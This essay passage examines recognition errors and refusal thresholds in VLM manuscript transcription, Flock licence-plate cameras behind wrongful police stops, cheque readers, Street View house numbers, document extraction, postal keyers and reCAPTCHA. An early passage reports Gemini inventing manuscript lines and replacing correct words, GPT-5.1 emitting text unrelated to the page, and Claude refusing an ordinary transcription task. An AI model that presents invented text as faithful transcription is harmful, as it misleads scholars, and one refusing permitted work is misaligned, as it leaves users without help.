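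The advantage of VLMs over traditional readers also depends on how the traditional reader was trained. On the Greek and Arabic editions that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested, a version of the traditional reader Kraken trained on similar books matched the best VLM in Greek, with a median CER of 4.1%, and beat it in Arabic, with 3.1% against 10.5%. The traditional systems in the Uruguayan comparison had not been trained on the archive in this way. Handwriting remains difficult for both kinds of system. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on historical documents in 29 groups of languages, where a perfect copy would score 100%. The best commercial VLM they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 80.9% on print and 63.6% on handwriting. Their own small model, trained on historical pages, scored 82.3% and 70.1%.

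Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, looked most closely at which errors a reader would notice. They trained a CTC reader on court records in heavily abbreviated Latin, then asked Gemini 3 Pro to correct its transcriptions without seeing the images. Across 20 test cases, the correction cut the word error rate from 17.8% to 11.9%. The medievalists on the team also sorted the errors in four lines of another case. The CTC reader made ten errors, nine of them obvious misspellings or nonsense that would send a scholar back to the manuscript. The corrected version had four errors, but three were misleading, including one where Gemini replaced a word that the CTC reader had read correctly and that was especially clear in the manuscript. The team therefore advises scholars to use the corrected version only alongside the uncorrected transcription.

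They also gave Gemini the images and asked it to transcribe the 20 cases by itself. In nine of them, it invented lines that appear nowhere in the manuscript. However, their prompt told it to take its best guess instead of writing "[?]", so the test does not show whether Gemini would have marked uncertain readings if allowed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model from late 2025, refused to transcribe the images. GPT-5.1 refused the longer cases, but when the researchers asked for just the first few lines, it produced text unrelated to the manuscript.

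## Licence plate misreads and police stops

Police can act on a misread licence plate within minutes. Automatic licence plate readers (ALPRs) photograph passing vehicles, turn the plates into text and compare the text with lists of plates that police are looking for. A dictionary can't catch misread characters in a plate, just as it can't catch misread digits in a dose. Police also stop innocent drivers when the camera has read the plate correctly but the list is wrong, and news reports often describe both kinds of mistake as camera errors.

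### From the camera to the stop

Flock Safety, the leading supplier of these cameras in the United States, says its roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and send the images to a cloud service, where software identifies the characters on each plate and details such as the vehicle's colour and make. The company says police get an immediate notification with the location if the plate is on a "hot list" of wanted vehicles. An officer may then look for the car and stop it.

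The main national hot list comes from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that the FBI manages and police forces across the country add to. States, counties and police departments also keep their own lists.

Flock's software measures its confidence in the characters it reads. In *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Feder asked Garrett Langley, who runs the company, how it handles uncertain readings. Langley gave the example of a five-letter plate on which the software has 99% confidence in four letters but only 80% in the last. He said Flock stores the image in that case and sends no alert, but he would not disclose the threshold for sending one.

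Withholding the alert is a sensible kind of refusal, but a reading that barely passes the threshold produces the same alert as one that passes easily. The whole plate can also be much less certain than each of its characters. If the threshold for each character were 95% and all seven characters only just reached it, the whole plate would be right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), assuming calibrated scores and independent errors.

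Officers probably never see the confidence scores. Flock's sample alerts show details such as the plate, the state, the colour and model of the car, and a place, but no score. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, Feder describes an officer in Minnesota opening the Flock app on a phone and showing him two photographs, one of the car and one of its plate. Some version of the software may display a score, but when Feder asked about confidence, Langley described it only as a filter that operates before an alert goes out.

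A photograph of a misread plate is more useful than a confidence score would be, because anyone can compare it with the listed number. This comparison can only prevent a mistaken stop if someone makes it beforehand.

### Stops after a misread character

The Institute for Justice is a law firm that represents residents of San Jose and Norfolk in lawsuits against their cities' camera networks. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collects cases from news reports and court records. Three of them began with a single wrong character:

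- In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours.
- In Morristown, Tennessee, in June 2024, a camera misread the letter O as a zero. Officers held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car.
- In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a camera misread a digit. Officers ordered a couple out of their SUV at gunpoint and left their six-week-old baby alone in the back. They realised the mistake several minutes later.

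If Flock's threshold was already in place, the software must have given each of these wrong characters a high score. A person can usually tell a 7 from a 2 in a clear photograph, so a comparison would probably have prevented the Toledo stop. But an O and a zero can look almost the same, so for a plate like the one in Morristown an officer might also need to check the registration or the car's model.

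Most misreads go unnoticed because the wrong string doesn't match a listed plate and no alert goes out. Police see only the misreads that happen to match one, so an officer can't expect a misread to look odd. In nearly two thirds of the institute's cases, officers discovered the error only after they had pointed guns at innocent people.

### How Roseville checks its alerts

The Roseville Police Department in California examined 1,427 alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies. It found that 1,011 of them (71%) came from misreads and 416 (29%) from correct matches. According to the department, none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. It requires six steps:

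1. A dispatcher looks at the photograph and decides whether the plate matches the one on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher contacts the agency that listed the plate to confirm that it is still wanted.
3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera last photographed the car.
4. Officers compare the plate on the car itself with the listed plate.
5. An officer reads the plate number aloud to the dispatcher.
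6. Officers may make a stop only after the department confirms an active criminal violation connected with the vehicle.

Looking at the photograph and the real plate catches misreads, and calling the other agency can reveal that the owner has already recovered the car. The alerts came in during 2023 and 2024 at about two a day, few enough for a dispatcher to examine each one. The count of zero wrongful stops is the department's own, but it shows that a very high rate of false alerts does not have to lead to them.

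The checks don't make the cameras more accurate. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* draws on police records that Business Insider obtained, including emails about "blatant misreads" and wanted vehicles that the cameras missed. The software kept reading a 9 on one resident's plate as an 8, which matched the plate of a stolen car. Red Banyan's *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by a public relations firm, reports that a resident's plate was misread at least six times and that a dispatch supervisor had memorised it. In April 2025, another supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

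Memorising a false alert saves time, but staff who have learned to ignore it might also ignore a true one. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* asks what would happen if someone really stole that resident's car.

Flock replied that Roseville had an unusual installation, with older hardware and cameras mounted higher and farther from the vehicles than the company recommends. The city had also asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces. Smaller, blurrier characters could plausibly cause extra misreads, so Roseville's 71% may not apply elsewhere. But Jalopnik points out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment and could have replaced the older cameras.

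Flock and the Roseville police both treat an alert as a lead for officers to verify. Jalopnik lists six states that legally require police to verify an alert before a traffic stop: Kentucky, New Hampshire, Montana, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. California does not, so Roseville's six steps are a local policy.

### Why accurate cameras can send mostly false alerts

A camera network can read nearly every plate correctly and still send mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cameras make a million readings and misread 1% of them, producing 10,000 wrong strings. If one in 1,000 of those strings matches a plate on the wanted list, police receive 10 false alerts. If five wanted cars also pass and the cameras read all five correctly, police receive five true alerts. Two thirds of the 15 alerts are then false.

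Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | False alerts | True alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Cameras misread 0.1% of plates | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 50 wanted cars pass | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Twice as many listed plates, but still five wanted cars | 20 | 5 | 80% |

If the misread rate were 1.2% and everything else stayed as in the original example, about 71% of the alerts would be false, as in Roseville. The city's figure therefore doesn't mean that its cameras misread 71% of all plates. Calculating how many they did misread would require the total number of readings.

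Misreads are random in the example, but a camera that misreads one car's plate may do so every time the car passes, so a single driver can account for many false alerts. The Institute for Justice reports that officers have also entered several variations of the same plate on the list, partly to allow for recognition errors. This helps the cameras find a wanted car whose plate they misread, but it also makes an innocent driver's plate more likely to match an entry.

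The rarity of wanted cars also limits how useful a confidence score could be to an officer. Suppose the software in the original example gave every reading a score of 99%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated over the million readings, since 1% are wrong. But two-thirds of the readings that triggered alerts would be wrong, even though an officer who saw "99%" beside an alert would have good reason to believe it. A useful score would have to estimate the chance that the alert is correct, which depends on the hot list and the number of wanted cars as well as on the image.

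When Feder asked about a claimed 99% success rate, Langley said the figure to worry about was how often Flock sends an alert for a misread plate. He said officers question fewer than one alert in a million. That is hard to reconcile with Roseville's records, which show 1,011 misreads over two years. Even if no other department had received any, Flock would have had to send more than a billion alerts in that time for the rate to fall below one in a million. Langley may be counting only the alerts that officers formally dispute, and not those they ignore.

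### What 93% accuracy could mean

The Institute for Justice cites another figure from Flock, which says its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 passing plates. The institute applies the remaining 7% to the company's 20 billion monthly readings and calculates that well over a billion readings a month are inaccurate.

This calculation assumes that the cameras misread all seven other plates. But "accurately capture" could also exclude plates the cameras failed to read at all, perhaps because of glare or a vehicle in the way. Those plates would not be among the 20 billion readings, so multiplying the two numbers would overcount misreads.

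Flock's other figures suggest a mixture of missed and misread plates. Red Banyan reports that the company claims to capture more than 98% of plates, with character recognition more than 96% accurate, under optimal conditions. If the 96% refers to whole plates, then 0.98 × 0.96 gives about 94 correct plates in every 100, which is close to 93. The cameras would miss two of the other six and misread four. At that rate, Flock would misread about 800 million plates a month, well below the institute's estimate.

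Red Banyan instead takes the 96% as the accuracy for each character. If errors are independent, only about 75% of seven-character plates would then be read entirely correctly (0.96⁷), which doesn't fit a claim of 93%. Flock has not published the method behind its figures, so neither interpretation is certain.

If a camera misses a plate, police may lose a chance to find a wanted car, but no innocent driver comes under suspicion. A misread can also lose the wanted car, and it can give police a false alert about someone else. The base-rate calculation needs the misread rate alone, so it can't use a single accuracy figure that combines misses and misreads.

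Outside testing could settle the question, but IPVM, which tests security cameras, says Flock blocked its repeated attempts over two years to buy the company's products at full price. Gadget Review's highly critical article *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* cites a 2021 IPVM test in which roughly 10% of readings gave the wrong state. Flock now claims to get the state right more than 97% of the time. A wrong state can matter even when every character is right, because another state may have issued the same combination to a different car.

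### Correct readings of wrong records

The Institute for Justice attributes only about a third of the mistakes in the cases it collected to machines. In the rest, officers entered the wrong information, failed to remove a plate from a list or misinterpreted the results. These proportions may not hold for false alerts in general, because the institute relies on cases that reached the news or the courts. Human and machine errors can have similar consequences. In Espanola, New Mexico, in July 2023, officers held a teenager at gunpoint after someone had entered incorrect information. That month, officers there also held two sisters at gunpoint because a camera had misread a digit.

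Some of the institute's cases don't involve reading a plate. In San Diego, police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had no plate number. Flock's software found a similar car by its appearance, but that car had been five miles away at the time of the crime. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

Outdated records also cause false alerts. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts that the Los Angeles police received in August and September 2025. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but further investigation found that the vehicles were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles. The inspector general explains that a plate can stay on a hot list after police have recovered the car because agencies update their records late.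 The review does not break down the 161 alerts by cause.

Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* attributed a "32.3 percent error rate" to Flock cameras, but the alerts in the review came from Axon cameras inside police cars. The percentage is 161 divided by the sum of 161 and 337, which leaves out most of the alerts. In all, 5,911 different plates triggered alerts, and 161 is 2.7% of that number. Neither percentage is a misread rate, and the inspector general warns that the outcome data are incomplete. For 4,575 of the alerts, the recorded outcome was "no action taken", which the software also enters when an officer selects nothing.

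404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* described the problem as wrongful stops. That is a serious possibility, but the review does not state how many of the 161 alerts ended in a stop. An officer could have discovered the outdated record before pulling anyone over.

A confidence score for the characters can't reveal an outdated record. A clearer plate raises the score even when the match is to a record that should have been removed. The Los Angeles police require officers to attempt to verify the record before a stop. The alert does not immediately show why the plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up on the computer in the car. Police may treat a suspected stolen car as dangerous. In 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, Los Angeles officers used high-risk tactics, which generally involve drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the vehicle.

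### An incomplete plate and two Range Rovers

In June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota. Feder, a motoring journalist who was reviewing the car, had gone there with his wife. Officers had followed the car through Flock alerts for days because they believed its plates were stolen. Hoggard (2026) reported the incident for a local television station as a camera error, in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*. The Institute for Justice also describes it as a misread, but the problem started with the hot list of wanted plates.

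A New Jersey manufacturer's plate, 34 03 DTM, went missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department wrongly entered it as 34 DTM, and as stolen rather than lost. The plate on Feder's car was 34 10 DTM. The two middle digits on these plates are much smaller than the other characters.

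Accounts differ on what the software read. Feder first wrote that it had not registered the small 10. Flock's spokesman, Joshua Thomas, said the software had correctly read 34 DTM. But in the later interview with Langley, Feder said the system had detected the 10 but had no instruction to take it into account. The published accounts do not include the stored text, which would settle the question.

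If the software left out the 10, a threshold for each character might not catch the error, because the other five characters could all have high scores and a missing character has no score. If the software did read the 10, the matching rule did not use it.

Flock's system would have flagged the car even if the 10 had been the normal size. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes Thomas as saying that the system looks for the listed characters and does not reject a plate that has others as well. Thomas said that police want it this way because they sometimes have only a partial plate at first, and that Flock trains officers to compare the full plate with the entry.

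Partial matching is useful when a witness remembers only some of the characters, but here the sheriff's department knew the whole plate. It left out two digits, so the entry could match up to 100 plates instead of one. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week.

Jalopnik notes that the alerts did not appear to distinguish a partial match from a full one. Like a tagged guess, a label such as "partial match: 34 10 DTM against 34 DTM" would have shown officers which characters to check. The officers had the photograph before the stop, and it clearly showed 34 10 DTM. Roseville's first step, comparing the photograph with the listed plate, would have revealed the difference, although a dispatcher unfamiliar with New Jersey's manufacturer plates might not have known what it meant.

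Thomas blamed the people who had entered too little information. That was the original mistake, but Flock's software then sent the incomplete entry to police as an ordinary match, and officers acted on it without resolving the difference. Correcting any one of these three mistakes would probably have prevented the stop.

Even after Plymouth police understood the mistake, only the sheriff's department could correct the national record. Langley said that a police department can suppress an alert in its own Flock system, but that this has no effect in neighbouring towns. An officer therefore advised Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there. Langley would like NCIC entries to expire unless the agency renews them, and would like other departments to be able to challenge entries they believe are wrong.

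In July, the same incomplete entry led an officer in Nebraska to stop another motoring journalist in a Range Rover, this time with the plate 34 08 DTM. Esterdahl (2026), in *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*, writes that the officer soon concluded that the car probably wasn't stolen but couldn't find its identification number in the police database. The manufacturer had never sold the car, so it had not gone through normal registration. The check took about 90 minutes in 98-degree heat. A replacement plate had reached the regional fleet office the day before, but nobody had put it on the car yet.

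## Cheque readers that may decline to answer

Flock withholds an alert when its software is unsure of a character, but would not disclose how sure the software has to be. A formula for setting such a threshold has existed since 1957, when C. K. Chow of the office-machine company Burroughs published a design for reading the magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits Chow's paper with introducing rejection, the older name for refusal, into automatic classification.

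The machine's read head turned each printed character into a varying voltage. Chow's design had one channel for each possible character, which measured how well that character explained the voltage. It also had a channel for refusal, and if that channel had the highest output, the machine returned no character. Chow considered undetected errors the most serious concern in designing such a machine. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints this paper and a sequel from 1970.

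### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a reader has a probability p of being right about a cheque. A wrong amount costs the bank E, a refusal costs R, and a correct reading costs nothing. An answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p)E on average, while refusing always costs R. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − p)E < R, or p > 1 − R/E

If a refusal costs $0.10 of a clerk's time and an undetected error costs $20, R/E is 0.005 and the reader should answer only when p is above 0.995. When a reading has a 99% chance of being right, answering costs $0.20 on average, twice as much as refusing.

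The right threshold depends only on how much an error costs relative to a check. A threshold of 0.80, the example in Microsoft's guidance, makes sense if an error costs five times as much as a check. For financial or medical records, Microsoft recommends a model with an accuracy score close to 100% and suggests adding human review.

The formula assumes that clerks never make mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption and subtracts the clerks' error rate from the threshold. If clerks misread 1% of the cheques they review, the threshold in the example falls from 0.995 to 0.985. If they misread nearly everything, perhaps because the ink is gone, no score is low enough to make a review worthwhile.

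### Error against coverage

Raising the threshold reduces both errors and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Chow's 1970 paper works out this curve for two equally likely characters whose signals vary around their averages in a bell curve. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give these results for 10,000 characters, with the costs from the example:

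| Answer only if p is at least | Refused | Misread | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (never refuse) | 0 | 227.5 | $4,550 |
| 90% | 680 | 54.0 | $1,150 |
| 99% | 1,965 | 8.2 | $360 |
| 99.5% | 2,489 | 4.4 | $340 |
| 99.9% | 3,922 | 1.0 | $410 |

The first 680 refusals prevent about 174 errors, or one for every four. Between 99.5% and 99.9%, preventing one error takes about 400 refusals, because nearly all the additional refused readings are correct.

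Chow proved that the slope of the curve at any point equals the probability of error that the threshold allows, which is R/E at the cheapest point. In the example, readings that barely fail the 99.5% test are wrong one time in 200. Catching one of those errors therefore takes 200 refusals at $0.10 each, or $20, which is also the cost of the error.

An operator who knows both costs can therefore calculate the best point on the curve. Many operators don't know what an error costs, so they set a maximum error rate and accept whatever coverage it allows. An office with few clerks may instead start from the number of refusals they can handle in a day.

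### A cheque reader from the 1990s

In June 1996, banks in the United States began using a reader, built into cheque machines from the company NCR, that handled ordinary ink. It read the amount in numerals and went on to process millions of cheques a day. The designers divided the work into five steps:

1. The program finds areas of the cheque that might contain the amount. On business cheques, the date or the cheque number can look like one.
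2. It cuts each area into pieces of ink and lists the ways they could combine into characters.
3. A neural network scores each combination against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for unknown or badly formed shapes.
4. A grammar removes strings that are not valid amounts.
5. The program adds up the penalties from the earlier steps and picks the amount with the lowest total.

The CRNN has no label for illegible characters, and the rubbish class is close to one. But the rubbish class was mainly meant to discard bad cuts, such as half an 8, and the bank never saw it in the output.

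The total penalty could not serve as a confidence score, because a faint cheque may have high penalties for every reading, including the right one. The designers instead compared the chosen amount with its rivals on the same cheque. A path here is one choice of area, cuts and characters:

confidence = (sum of e^(−penalty) over paths that give the chosen amount) ÷ (sum of e^(−penalty) over all valid paths)

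If a cheque has two possible readings, with penalties of 2 and 3, the better one gets a confidence of 73%. On another cheque, with penalties of 6 and 14, the better reading gets 99.97%, even though its penalty is three times that of the first cheque's better reading. The score covers only the readings on the program's list, so if the first step misses the amount and finds only the date, a wrong answer can get a high score.

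On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and gave no answer for 17%. An earlier system's figures on the same cheques were 68%, 1% and 31%. The designers kept the error rate at 1% and measured progress by the fall in unanswered cheques. About 1.2% of the new system's answers were wrong (1 ÷ 83), an estimate based on only six or seven errors.

The banks considered automatic reading worthwhile once a system read half the cheques correctly with no more than 1% wrong. A refused cheque goes to a human operator, as every cheque did before automation, so a refusal adds little cost. An undetected error moves the wrong amount of money, and the bank may learn of it only when a customer complains.

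The target also gives a rough idea of what the banks thought an error cost. For every 100 cheques, a system that just met the target would save 51 manual readings and make one error. If that was the break-even point, an error cost less than about 51 times as much as a manual reading, since the savings also had to pay for the machine.

### House numbers at human-level accuracy

Google faced a similar choice when it added house numbers from its Street View photographs to its maps. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) explain in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a wrong number leads people to the wrong place. Declining to read a number matters less because Google has often photographed the same building several times, and another picture may be clearer.

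Their network estimates how many digits the number has and what each digit is, then multiplies the probabilities. In their example, the network reads 175 with a probability of 0.9 for the length and 0.9 for each digit, so the whole number has a probability of 0.66. The network also has an output for "more than five digits", so it can detect numbers too long for it to read.

Human operators got about 98% of house numbers right, so Goodfellow and colleagues measured coverage at that accuracy. On a public set of house numbers the network was 96% accurate without refusals. By refusing 4.4% of the images, it reached 98%. A harder internal set shows more of the curve:

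| Accuracy of the answers | Coverage | Refused per 10,000 | Wrong answers per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 100% | 0 | 900 |
| 98% | 89% | 1,100 | 178 |
| 99% | 83% | 1,700 | 83 |

About two thirds of the first 1,100 refused readings were wrong, but only about 16% of the next 600 were. Going from 98% to 99% therefore makes sense only if a wrong number on the map does more than six times as much harm as a missing one.

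Google had transcribed close to 100 million house numbers by then. At 98% accuracy, about 2 million would be wrong. "Human-level" accuracy can still leave many errors, and a company that wanted fewer would have needed a better check than a single human operator.

### Document readers in 2026

Companies now use thresholds with VLMs in the same way they once did with cheque and house-number readers. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) states the aim as accepting as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted fields below a set limit. The accuracy of the readings limits what any threshold can achieve. On one difficult set of receipts, only 49% of the extracted fields were correct, so even a system with a perfect confidence score could accept no more than 49.5% of the fields at 99% accuracy.

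*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the government of Bangladesh now uses. A small VLM drafts each record, and a person always checks the draft. If the model gave every token in every field a probability of at least 0.99, the person checks the page quickly and can approve it with one key. Otherwise, the person reviews the page field by field.

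On index pages from villages that were not in the training data, the rule sent 52.8% (2,702 pages) to the quick check, and 19 of those contained an error. Nearly three quarters of the pages that went to full review were also completely correct, so most of the refusals were unnecessary. They still took less work to handle than refusals by the old cheque readers, because the operator received a draft to correct. In a timing study, operators completed full reviews of index pages 2.9 times as fast as they could type the pages, and quick checks 3.3 times as fast. Giving operators more help with each refusal lowers R, which makes a strict threshold more practical.

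Other businesses want to approve some readings without any human check. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, treats a wrongly approved value as a financial or compliance error and an unnecessary review as a small loss of efficiency. The study tested two VLMs on invoices and advertising orders, with a limit of 10% on the share of approved fields that could be wrong. The models' confidence scores allowed automatic approval of only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields. A separate score, built from checks on the page and the extracted value, raised this to between 49% and 72%. A 10% limit is high for a bank. If one approved field in ten is wrong, automatic approval is cheaper than checking every field only when an error costs less than ten checks.

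### When the probability is wrong

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities p are inaccurate, and recommends separate thresholds for different classes. Suppose that readings with a score of 99.6% are right only 97% of the time. They pass the 99.5% threshold, but each one costs the bank $0.60 on average, while a refusal would have cost $0.10.

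The smudged word that a language prior turned into "dog" scored 98%. It would pass a threshold of 95% and fail one of 99.5%, but neither result would reflect the pixels, which matched "dag" better. If "dog" had been 999 times as common as "dag" instead of 99 times, the same smudge would have scored 99.8% and passed both. In such cases, a stricter threshold mainly selects more common words.

Language models can also be confident about text that is already garbled. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) explains that a strong model working from an unreadable source assigns high probability to the tokens it writes about OCR noise. It reports accuracy of 73.3% before any fields were refused and 99.1% after 20% were refused. Those figures can't describe the same set of fields, because refusing 20% would raise accuracy from 73.3% to at most 91.6%, even if every refused field was wrong. In Microsoft's newer document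 service, a large language model both extracts the fields and assigns their confidence scores. Jin and colleagues found that scores of this kind were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence scores can also be too low. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), the average confidence was 0.781, but auditors who checked 20 statements found every extraction correct. A 99.5% threshold would have refused many good readings. The sample was small, though. Even if 14% of all statements contained an error, a sample of 20 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

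The same arithmetic makes high thresholds hard to test. A company that wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 0.5% of its accepted readings are wrong needs to check about 600 accepted readings and find no errors. The result also applies only to similar documents. Munim and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one group of villages, and it gave 98.7% on another. At their stricter threshold, accuracy was still below 99% in five of 15 villages. They advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of the pages that pass.

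### The case against frequent refusal

Every refusal takes someone's time, so too many can wipe out the saving from automation. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies flaws in industrial surfaces, a threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of 270 images to people, who would have found two errors. Both were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with only 14 reviews, though this is easy to see only in hindsight. If an error costs 200 times as much as a review, as in the cheque example, even 237 reviews would have cost less than the two errors.

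Refusals also cause delays. A cheque can wait an hour for a clerk, but a number plate reading that comes an hour late is of little use to an officer looking for a moving car. When a system declines to read a prescription, the patient may go without the medicine while the pharmacist tries to reach the doctor.

Frequent refusals can also make the human check worse. A reviewer who finds two errors in 237 items has little reason to look closely at the next one, and a manager has a reason to lower the threshold or switch the check off. In Roseville, a dispatch supervisor had already memorised one plate that kept causing false alerts. Lonkar therefore recommends recording how often reviewers catch an error, accept one, or change a correct reading. If reviewers make more mistakes as their workload rises, the extra refusals may prevent fewer errors than the formula predicts.

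A misreading is worth risking when its expected cost, (1 − p)E, is less than the cost of a check. If an error costs less than a check, the system should always answer, as is often the case with a search index for old books or a photographed shopping list. Errors also cost less when a later step reliably catches them. On a bank statement, for example, a misread payment usually conflicts with the running balance, so E is only the cost of correcting it.

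Later steps in the process may not catch a wrong dose. If a call to the doctor costs $5 and the harm from a wrong dose averages $50,000, the confidence needed to accept a reading of the smudged digit on the prescription without calling is 99.99%. The clinic's fax number on the same sheet might need only 80%, so a single threshold for the page would not suit both.

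## Sending doubtful words to people in mail sorting and reCAPTCHA

When a machine rejects text as unreadable, a person has to read it. The United States Postal Service has paid people to do this since 1994. A web security test called reCAPTCHA later gave similar work to users of more than 40,000 websites, a few seconds at a time. Both schemes recover words that the machine could not read, but they do much less to correct words that it misread with confidence.

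### Keyers in Salt Lake City

A sorting machine photographs each envelope, and software tries to read the address. If the software can't, the image goes to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer reads it and types in what is missing. The system then sends a barcode to a sorter, which puts it on the envelope, and the letter rejoins the automated mail.

WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* reports that sorting 1,000 letters by hand costs more than $55, compared with about $5 for automated sorting. A keyer handles 879 images an hour on average, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. At those prices, an hour of keying saves about $44 in sorting costs compared with sorting the same letters by hand.

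The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and within three years there were 55. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports that the centres processed 19 billion images in 1997. By the end of 2002 only 20 of the stand-alone centres remained, and since 2014 the one in Salt Lake City has been the only one left. The most recent figures in the table come from USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

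| Year | Centres | Images per day | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 52 million | about 32,000 keyers at the peak |
| 2015 | 1 | 5.5 million | more than 1,600 |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 million | about 870 keyers |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million | more than 730 |

People now send fewer handwritten letters, and the software has improved. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of all addresses, and by 2024 they could read about 99%. Recognition of handwriting improved the most. Mailing Systems Technology, a trade magazine, reports that a reader introduced in 1995 to retry rejected mail at first read 2% of handwritten addresses and later read 89%. The keyers' work may shrink further, since USPS OIG's *Postal Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists address recognition among more than 35 uses of AI that the Postal Service has approved or is testing. Their jobs have also become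 harder, because the machines now handle all the easy mail.

USPS's *Chapter 2*, on postal operations in 2002, explains that the system often shows keyers the machine's partial results with the image, so that they can finish the address with few keystrokes. USPS's *A little bit of everything* gives a target speed of 7,150 keystrokes an hour, which works out to about eight per image. One keyer's answer is enough to send the letter on. Tests twice a week check keyers' speed and accuracy.

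Keyers cannot resolve some addresses either, often because information is missing. A child may write only "Grandma" on the envelope. One keyer received a letter addressed to "the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore", with a ZIP code, and sent it to the post office for that ZIP code in the hope that somebody there would know the house. A system that can only accept or reject a whole address could not have passed on the part that was certain and left the rest to someone with local knowledge.

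Few other countries have such centres. Canada Post representatives once came to study the method, but Canada decided to require customers to print their addresses instead.

### A known word and an unknown word

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, typically by asking the visitor to type some distorted characters. In 2008, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, published in *Science*, described a version that used the answers to transcribe old books and newspapers. It worked as follows:

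1. Two OCR programs read a scanned page. The system marks a word as suspicious if the programs disagree about it or if it is not in an English dictionary.
2. A visitor to a website sees the suspicious word beside a control word, whose correct reading the system already knows. Both are distorted further, and their order is random.
3. If the visitor types the control word correctly, the answer for the other word counts as one vote. Each OCR program's guess counts as half a vote.
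4. The system accepts a reading once it has at least 2.5 votes.

Suppose the printed word is "modern" and the programs read "modern" and "modem". If two visitors type "modern", their votes and the first program's add up to 2.5, and the system accepts the reading. If neither program had read the word correctly, a third visitor would have to agree with the first two. The word would then become a control word for other visitors. The two programs together contribute at most one vote, so every accepted reading needs at least two people to agree on it.

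About 68% of suspicious words needed only two answers, and another 18% needed three. To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had two professionals transcribe 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, printed between 1860 and 1970. Of 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong (99.1% accuracy), while a standard OCR program got 3,976 wrong (83.5%). The professionals' own transcription originally contained 189 errors, so website visitors did nearly as well as the professionals.

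Visitors read the doubtful words without seeing the rest of the sentence or the OCR programs' guesses. Those guesses still counted as votes, but visitors could not simply agree with them. The control word checked every visitor as they answered, whereas the Postal Service tests its keyers twice a week.

Visitors could also press a button for a new pair of words. If six visitors rejected a word this way before any reading won the vote, the system discarded it as unreadable. This rule is cruder than the voting rule, because a visitor might be rejecting the control word, or a legible word that the added distortion had made too hard to read. The system discarded at most 4% of suspicious words, and an editor would want a gap tag in place of each.

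### Checking a reading instead of typing it

The two schemes differed in whether they showed people the machine's reading. Showing it saves keystrokes, but a person who sees a plausible answer may look less carefully at the image. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

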